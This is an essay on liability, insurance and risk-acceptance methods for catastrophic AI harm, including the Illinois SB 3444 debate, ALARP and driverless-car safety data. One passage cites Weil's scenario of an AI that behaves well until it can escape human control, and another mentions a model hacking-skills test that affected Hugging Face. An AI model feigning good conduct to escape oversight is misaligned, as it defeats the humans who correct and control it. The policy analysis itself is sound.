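Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay what a court orders. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $100 million a year, and victims and taxpayers bear the other $900 million in expected harm.

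Suppose a precaution would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. It is worth buying at any price below that. Under strict liability, the developer would pay at most $50 million for it, because its expected liability would fall by only that much. A negligence rule gives a slightly stronger incentive. If the law requires the precaution, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so it would pay up to $100 million to escape liability altogether. Under either rule, the developer would turn down a precaution that cost $200 million.

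The true incentive may be even weaker. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that smaller AI companies mostly own software, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell after a collapse, and that their staff can leave. Valuations have risen sharply since then. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and much of it would be lost after a disaster.

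Some plausible disasters would cost far more than $1 trillion. Many experts and AI developers warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident does modest harm but in a way that suggests it "easily could have been much worse", in the words of a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute. The added damages would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

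Suppose the $100 billion developer also has a 10% chance each year of a small escape that does $10 million of damage. To make up the missing $900 million a year, a court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages each time a small escape happened. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $500 million a year, about as much as society would gain.

The remedy works only if near misses are fairly common. If small escapes had only a 1% chance each year, the award would have to be $90 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. If the chance were below about 0.9%, the developer couldn't pay the award. Weil accepts in a LawAI blog post that liability doesn't work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes how there might be no warning. A system that understands its situation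 could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

Developers might also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. In the example, a filter that stopped every small escape but did nothing about the catastrophic risk would save the developer $900 million a year. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could be a problem. The proposed solution is to base the award largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction, which AI researchers disagree about.

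*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 900 times. Trout also doubts that courts could identify accidents closely enough linked to catastrophe, or that developers would learn much from such an indirect signal.

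The Hugging Face incident would be a natural test case, because a jury could reasonably find that a more capable model might have done far worse. But the jury would have no sound way to choose between awarding $100 million and awarding $10 billion.

### What insurers cover now

Trout and colleagues explain that most insurance for harm by AI agents is accidental, because it comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They have not charged for this risk and often can't tell how much of it they hold. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

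Insurers are now removing this coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes general liability coverage for bodily injury and property damage, among other harms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. Seven insurers account for over 60% of the exclusion filings, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I". Trout and colleagues found that regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms.

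The standard exclusion applies to any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A scheduling agent that writes messages to nurses would probably count. A hospital whose policy has this exclusion would have to turn to its malpractice insurance or buy separate coverage for the agent.

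Separate coverage exists, but its limits are too low for large developers. Some insurers add AI coverage to existing policies, often with a low limit. Others sell dedicated policies for problems such as invented facts and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. If a developer supplied the scheduling agent to 1,000 hospitals and it caused $2.5 billion of harm a year, a $50 million policy would pay for 2% of one year's harm.

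Insurers are particularly worried that many customers will claim at once. Three companies supply over 80% of the foundation models that businesses use, so one fault could injure people at thousands of businesses in the same week. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. The exclusion would protect insurers from ruin but leave the hospital uninsured against the faults it is least able to prevent.

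An insurer can require precautions as a condition of coverage, much as fire insurers require sprinklers. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to examine an agent's safeguards, have experts attack it, and use its test scores to set the price of coverage. Several standards could support this, but their requirements differ greatly. ISO 42001, an international standard, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, while AIUC-1 requires agents to meet set benchmarks in quarterly tests. This comparison comes from an interested party. Trout and colleagues disclose that Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops AIUC-1.

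### Compulsory insurance

Even the largest policies would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay $20 billion themselves. For companies of that size, the main reason to require insurance is that an insurer would inspect them and charge them more for taking risks.

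A badly designed requirement would achieve neither purpose. Trout predicts that if a legislature made every AI business carry $100 million of liability insurance, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent's safety decisions.

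Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need a policy of around $2 billion or more from a highly rated insurer that it doesn't own. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Weil would also require liability insurance, with the amount rising as a model gains dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

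The price of insurance can influence a developer more than the payout would suggest. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a catastrophe policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year. At 8%, a $300 million policy costs $24 million a year. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected payout is only $300,000, so most of the price reflects the insurer's uncertainty about the risk. A developer that could prove its safeguards worked might lower its rate from 10% to 6%. On a $2 billion policy, that would save it $80 million a year, more than the $50 million it would save in expected liability by halving its risk.

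No insurer would currently sell that policy. Trout expects commercial insurers to refuse most coverage above $500 million, in which case requiring insurance would amount to banning frontier AI development. Trout therefore suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide the coverage if the developers don't.

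American nuclear plants already buy insurance from two specialised insurers, one of which is a mutual. The other, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find. AI would be harder to inspect because models change every few months, much faster than reactors do.

A single insurer for the whole industry could also weaken safety under negligence law. Trout warns that, because courts often judge care by industry practice, the insurer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. It would have little reason to pay for research showing that all its customers were careless. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because a lower standard wouldn't reduce what the insurer had to pay.

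### Price-Anderson and the effect of a cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident and makes sure that money up to the limit is available. Trout and colleagues describe three layers:

1. Ordinary insurance pays about the first $500 million.
2. The operators of all the country's reactors together pay about the next $13 billion. They owe this money only if an accident happens.
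3. The government is responsible for the rest. The act doesn't fix an amount, and Congress would have to decide how much to pay.

Suppose ten AI developers had a similar arrangement, with liability capped at $50 billion per disaster and each paying $5 billion, whoever was at fault. The effect would depend on the size of the company that caused the disaster. In both rows of the table, the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year.

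| Worth of the company at fault | Victims collect without a cap | Victims collect with the cap and pool | Company's expected yearly liability for its own disasters, without and with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $5 million; $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $100 million; $5 million |

The pool guarantees victims of a small company ten times as much as they could otherwise collect. With a large company, however, the cap halves what victims collect and saves the company $95 million a year in expected liability. That saving subsidizes risk, and the company receives it whether or not it is careful.

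Pooling also means that one developer's care saves the others money. If the $100 billion company halves its risk, it saves itself $2.5 million a year and the other nine developers $22.5 million. Those nine therefore have good reason to inspect it and press it to improve. Trout and colleagues credit this kind of peer pressure with much of the nuclear industry's success in policing itself. It is doubtful that it would work among AI companies, because they compete fiercely and guard their methods, while most nuclear operators sell electricity in different regions.

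Trout and colleagues also describe a version called residual liability, in which the rest of the industry pays only what the company at fault cannot. In the example, the $100 billion company would pay everything it owned and the other nine would add $45 billion, so victims would collect $145 billion. The company would still face its full $100 million of expected liability, and its competitors would still have a reason to watch it. Residual liability is clearly better than a cap that protects companies able to pay more.

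The case for a cap is that insurers and investors may stay away without one. An insurer can price a loss of up to $500 million more easily than an unlimited one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines couldn't fly and builders couldn't get loans, because their contracts required insurance they could no longer buy. Congress responded with a federal guarantee, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy. They cite evidence that it made businesses less careful. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a small profit.

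*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent, proposes that for a narrow set of AI catastrophes, as for nuclear accidents, liability should be strict, limited, and placed on the developer alone. Victims would know whom to sue, and businesses that only use a model would not need catastrophe insurance. But a hospital or bank that switched off a model's safeguards would escape liability, so the developer should at least be able to recover the money from a customer that behaved recklessly.

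### Public compensation funds

A public fund can pay victims regardless of who was at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) presents no-fault compensation as a way to quickly help people harmed by AI agents. It would suit victims who can't prove which system hurt them or whose injuries are too small to justify a lawsuit.

How the fund raises its money determines whether it also encourages care. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such funds do more to encourage carelessness than any other form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation. An equal levy on AI developers would have the same fault and would raise too little. If ten developers each paid $100 million a year, the fund would take 1,000 years to collect $1 trillion.

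*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government instead charge each developer according to its risk. The developer with the 1 in 1,000 risk would pay $1 billion a year, or $500 million if it halved the risk. In principle this fully solves the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays for the whole risk in advance. The government could spend the money on safety research. That is the only sensible use for it if the risk is human extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate.

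The premium would be hard to set. If credible estimates of the risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair premium ranges from $100 million to $10 billion a year. Developers would fight any figure in court. But even a premium set too low would be better than the present system, in which developers pay nothing in advance for the harm they could never cover. The government could start with a modest charge and reduce it for developers whose safeguards pass independent tests.

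### The Illinois liability shield

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have removed almost all liability for developers whose frontier models caused a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

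To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its assessments. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's rules for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. It would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was merely careless would keep it.

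SB 3444's thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, but its effect is the opposite. If an agent acting alone did $2 billion of damage, the institute's bill would make even a careful developer pay, while SB 3444 would excuse a careless one. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could also owe less for a larger disaster, such as $900 million for $900 million of damage but nothing for $1.1 billion.

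OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set a very low standard and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

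Unlike Price-Anderson, SB 3444 created no fund and required no insurance, so victims would have lost their claims and received nothing in exchange. It would also have removed the little incentive that liability now provides. The $100 billion developer's expected liability would have fallen from $100 million a year to zero unless it was reckless.

A narrower liability shield could be worth having. Haykel notes that immunity can, in principle, encourage companies to be open about their practices. But the developer should have to submit to independent audits and pay for harm up to a high limit, with insurance or other assets set aside to cover it. The shield should remove only liability above that limit, and the government should commit in advance to compensating victims for at least part of the harm beyond it.

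OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", and said that people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for support. Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor had earlier described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action recorded on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

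OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July. It requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and, from 2028, to have outside auditors check whether they do. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). No company will spend $200 million on a precaution to avoid a $3 million penalty, so the law's effect on catastrophic risk will depend mainly on what the auditors find and who acts on it.

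## Choosing a method for deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even when liability and insurance determine who pays for the harm an AI system does, someone must still decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for the system to operate. Regulators of factories, reactors and roads have faced that decision for decades, and the methods they use can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

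For example, the hospital's scheduling agent schedules 10,000 patients a year and, with nurse review, causes one serious injury every two years. If one in five of those injuries is fatal, each patient's yearly risk of death from the agent is 1 in 100,000.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Under cost-benefit analysis, an activity is acceptable if its total benefits to society exceed its total costs, including the expected harm. This applies the comparison in the Hand formula to a whole policy. Because the harm may include deaths, analysts need a price for small changes in the risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

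The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used about £1 million in 2001, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE stresses that the figure is not what society thinks a real person's life is worth, or fair compensation for losing it.

Putting a price on risk helps a government save more people with the same money. If it spends $100 million on a safety rule that prevents one death for every $50 million, it saves two people. If it spends the same amount on a rule that prevents one for every $5 million, it saves 20. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that societies often give too much weight to vivid but unlikely dangers and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to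 driving and diet.

The main failure is that a total doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose all the agent's injuries fall on the 1,000 patients whose records mix two languages. The total is unchanged, so the analysis gives the same result, but each of those patients now faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and the other 9,000 face none. Economists sometimes reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the analysis doesn't require them to, and patients who die can't be compensated.

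Like the Hand formula, the method also gives little guidance when estimates of a disaster's likelihood differ widely.

### ALARP and the British limits

British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner can leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice it involves and the risk it would avert. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

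The hospital's surgeon review, which the Hand formula doesn't require, falls between those extremes, costing 1.6 times as much as the harm it prevents. HSE has no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s it suggested a factor of two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. The hospital would have to pay for the surgeon review under either factor. A third review would cost $2 million and prevent $625,000 of harm, a ratio of 3.2, so the hospital would have to pay for it only if the patients' risk counted as high.

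HSE applies this test within numerical limits, which it published in 2001.

| Who or what is at risk | Yearly risk | HSE's view |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's life | Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, except for unusual groups |
| The life of a member of the public, exposed for society's benefit | Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Anyone's life | Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 50 or more lives in one accident at a major industrial site | Above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

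Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The scheduling agent's risk, 1 in 100,000, is in this range. But if all the injuries happen to the 1,000 patients with mixed-language records, their risk is exactly at the limit for the public. A regulator can therefore use a ceiling on each person's risk to detect unfairness that cost-benefit analysis would not show, but only by measuring the risk to the right group.

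ALARP's strength is combining a minimum level of protection for everyone with a weighing of costs and benefits. HSE considers neither sufficient alone. Regulators who guarantee protection without considering costs may plan for unrealistic worst cases, while those who only weigh costs and benefits set no upper limit on risk. HSE also rejects simply requiring the best available technology, which could force a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicine factory.

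The word "grossly" is the test's weak point because, as HSE admits, no simple formula can determine whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inspectors usually avoid the problem by checking whether a company follows recognised good practice. If a new technology has no such practice, the company must estimate the risk and the cost of reducing it, and so faces all the difficulties of cost-benefit analysis.

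Companies can also come to treat a numerical limit as the goal. Firms widely use the 2001 limits to set targets, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the results in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE describes the limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one in 13,000 British workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died on the job, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the limit.

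### Comparison with risks people already accept

HSE defends its lower limit partly by pointing out that people willingly use electricity, which carries a roughly one-in-a-million risk of death each year. The engineer Chauncey Starr turned such comparisons into a general method in 1969, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Starr assumed that society reaches a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that accident statistics show what risks people will accept.

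Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of each activity's benefit. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

The method is appealing because it relies on what people do. Someone who tells a pollster that no risk is acceptable may still drive to work every morning. The method also exposes inconsistency, because a regulator who bans one technology but permits a more dangerous one with the same benefits has to explain why.

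But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or have no say. A miner who takes the only job in town hasn't agreed that the mine is safe enough. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. But the levels of risk they said would be acceptable were higher for activities and technologies with greater benefits.

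The sample was too small and unrepresentative to show what level of risk the public would choose, but it does show that tolerating a risk differs from approving of it. Fischhoff and colleagues later added that people accept a risk only as part of an option they prefer to the alternatives. A patient might accept a dangerous operation because the disease is worse, then reject the same operation once a safer treatment exists.

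HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people has a similar weakness. HSE based it on the risk from the industrial site at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. A decision about one existing site, which would have been expensive to close, became a guide for other sites. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

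### The precautionary principle

Comparisons with familiar risks are least useful for a technology that could do an unfamiliar kind of damage. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

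The Rio version guards against waiting for proof of harm before acting. Such proof often comes after the harm, as it did with asbestos, and the people who profit from a product have little reason to look for it. HSE applies this idea by reasoning from credible bad scenarios. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, regulators can assume it does and control it strictly while research continues.

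The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because precautions carry risks too. Banning a drug that might have side effects can kill the patients it would have cured. A rule that forbids any action with uncertain risks would therefore forbid both selling the drug and banning it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, especially the dangers of doing without something new.

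In the hospital example, a regulator who kept the agent out until its designer had proved it safe would leave patients with human schedulers, who cause three times as many serious injuries.

Sunstein still accepts a narrower form of precaution. When one option could lead to catastrophe and nobody can estimate the probability, he supports giving special weight to the worst outcome. This principle needs a threshold of plausibility, because people can imagine almost anything causing a catastrophe. It also doesn't determine what to do when inaction could be catastrophic too.

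### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer puts the burden of proof on the regulator. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should intervene beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Otherwise, he thinks society can deal with problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition and new social habits.

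The best reason for this approach is that nobody can fully predict what a technology is good for. A licensing agency hears about the accidents it allowed but rarely about the useful products it blocked, so it tends to be too cautious. Experiments also produce information about risk that no amount of advance study would reveal.

Arizona's experience with self-driving cars supports both sides. The state invited companies to test there in 2015 under very light rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, while its backup driver was looking at a phone. The governor then suspended Uber's tests. Other companies continued, and Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered more miles in Phoenix than anywhere else. The state corrected the problem, but only after the death of someone who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

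Relying on later correction works only if someone can identify the harm, stop it and pay for it. That weakens Thierer's case for using this approach with AI, because a disaster could cost more than the developer owns and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Thierer accepts that immediate, irreversible and catastrophic threats may justify some precaution, so he and Sunstein differ mostly over how much evidence a regulator needs before putting a threat in that category.

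### Rights and consent

Some philosophers object to weighing risks against benefits in this way. On a strict rights-based view, no benefit to some people justifies imposing a risk on others who haven't consented. T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he suffers.

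The example shows why it seems wrong to let 1,000 patients bear all the danger so that 9,000 others can have faster operations. Each of the 9,000 gains some convenience, while each of the 1,000 faces a risk of death. Adding up the convenience doesn't give the 1,000 a reason to accept the arrangement.

However, a right not to face any risk without consent would make ordinary life impossible if taken literally. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and no driver can get permission from all of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposed in 2003 that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians put up with the risk from ambulances and delivery vans because they also benefit from these vehicles.

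Hansson's version is much more usable. It would allow the scheduling agent if every group of patients was safer than under human schedulers, and reject it if patients with mixed-language records were worse off and didn't gain enough in some other way. The difficult part is deciding how broadly to define the system, since a company could claim that everyone benefits from "innovation" in general.

### What separates the methods

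The methods mostly agree when the people exposed to a risk also receive the benefits, the harm is reversible and the probabilities are known. For example, a surgeon and a patient can choose between two well-studied treatments by comparing the outcomes. The methods start to disagree when any of these three conditions doesn't hold.

Cost-benefit analysis gives the same result whether or not the people who gain are the people exposed to the risk, but rights-based views and HSE's ceiling on risk may not. For example, OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills exposed Hugging Face to risk, though Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run it. The exposed group's lack of choice is a good reason to require more than a net benefit.

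Reversibility matters because waiting can be valuable even when an activity already looks worthwhile. Suppose an AI agent would bring $20 million in benefits if it is sound, but has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would wipe out those benefits and cause $1 billion in damage. Waiting a year would reveal any flaw but reduce the benefits by $2 million.

| Decision | Expected result if nobody can stop the damage | Expected result if the designer can stop it at $50 million |
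|---|---|---|
| Release now | $9.8 million | $19.3 million |
| Wait a year and test | $17.8 million | $17.8 million |

Releasing now passes a simple cost-benefit test in both columns because the expected result is positive. But waiting is better if the damage is irreversible, while releasing is better if the designer can shut the agent down in time. Including delay among the options, as a careful analyst would, removes much of the conflict between cost-benefit analysis and precaution.

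That calculation needs the 1% figure. If experts can't agree whether the chance is 1% or one in a million, the regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse. An unnecessary delay would cost $2 million and releasing a flawed agent would cost $1 billion, so precaution is reasonable here. Precaution would be much less reasonable if the delay caused deaths.

### The careful and competent driver

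Driverless cars are the best test of these methods because they put strangers at risk, promise large benefits and now have a substantial accident record. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

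Requiring automated vehicles to match careful drivers is stricter than requiring them to match average drivers, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation with ten draft principles, proposed the careful-driver standard and nothing stricter. The government argued that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would conflict with planned international rules and delay a technology likely to save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-driver standard and 39% opposed it.

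The draft describes how a vehicle should behave, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, instead of setting a maximum crash rate. Examiners can test this behavior before a car goes on sale. But software can drive flawlessly in every test and still fail in a way no human would. The Department for Transport expects good behavior to produce good results, and the act requires a yearly check of whether it does. Secondary legislation is due by the second half of 2027, according to the department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

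The department rejected a numerical target mainly because British trials are too small to prove that a car meets one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated the size of the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that a car with the same death rate would cover *n* miles without a death is

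e^(−1.09 × n / 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 275 million. A fleet must therefore drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

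### The latest crash data

Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. It hasn't passed RAND's test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car. RAND's test also uses a national death rate, which includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

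Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer. Waymo compares its record with that of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
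| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where average drivers would have had 58. British law uses the careful driver as its benchmark, and nobody has measured how often careful drivers crash. But a driver five times as safe as average would have had about 12 serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's cars would probably meet the careful-driver standard in these cities, at least for injuries.

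Waymo produces these figures itself, although it builds them from crash reports that federal law requires and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report, which could make its record look better than it is. The figures for human drivers probably miss some serious crashes too. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore weak evidence about safety on a Scottish lane in winter, or about another company's software.

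### RAND's case for early deployment

Kalra and David Groves argued in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They simulated hundreds of possible futures and compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly every case over the first 15 years, and waiting never produced a clear advantage in the long run. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. Self-driving cars improve by driving, so a government that keeps them off the road also slows their improvement.

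An invented example shows the reasoning and where it could fail. Suppose human drivers kill 4,000 people a year and driverless cars could replace them. If a government allows the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers, they become 75% safer after five years on the road. If it waits, developers need ten years of testing to make them 75% safer.

| Policy | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
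| Early release | 47,000 |
| Waiting until cars are 75% safer | 30,000 |
| Early release, then a ban from year 2 to year 14 after a public outcry | 18,400 |

Early release is the better choice unless the chance of such a ban exceeds about 59%. The evidence suggests that any backlash would be narrower. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo continued to operate in the same city.

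The example also counts only total deaths, and a car that is 10% safer overall could still be more dangerous for cyclists. Suppose total deaths fall from 100 to 90 while cyclists' deaths rise from 10 to 15. The cars would pass a cost-benefit analysis, but a cyclist who never rides in them could fairly object. The British draft addresses this with a principle against any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group of road users. This would still allow some increase, so the final text should state how much.

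Applied to cars with Waymo's record in the cities where it operates, the methods come closer together than their supporters might expect.

| Method | Decision | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Allow and expand | Costs far above the value of the injuries avoided |
| ALARP | Allow, but keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly disproportionate | A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for any member of the public |
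| Comparison with accepted risks | Allow, because people accept more dangerous human drivers | Evidence that people never really accepted that danger |
| Precautionary principle | The strong version gives no answer, since banning and allowing both cost lives | A plausible fault that could strike the whole fleet at once |
| Permissionless innovation | Allow without prior approval | Strong evidence of serious harm |
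| Hansson's rights-based view | Allow, because every measured group is safer | A group whose risk rises |

Human driving kills about 1,600 people a year in Great Britain, or about one person in 41,000, so it would also fall in the middle region of HSE's framework. Replacing every human driver with a self-driving system 20 times safer would lower the risk to about 1 in 820,000, still just above the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

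There is less agreement about a new model of car with no record. Under permissionless innovation, it would be allowed on the road, while a cautious regulator would want proof of safety that can only come from driving it. A gradual release solves most of this problem. The company can start with a few cars in one district, which it can withdraw immediately, and expand as evidence accumulates. A bad software update can reach every car overnight, so each major update should also go to a small number of cars first.

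### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many people want driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China and estimated that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. About half the respondents hoped for a risk 100 times lower than today's. Waymo's record on serious injuries would meet the first standard but not the second.

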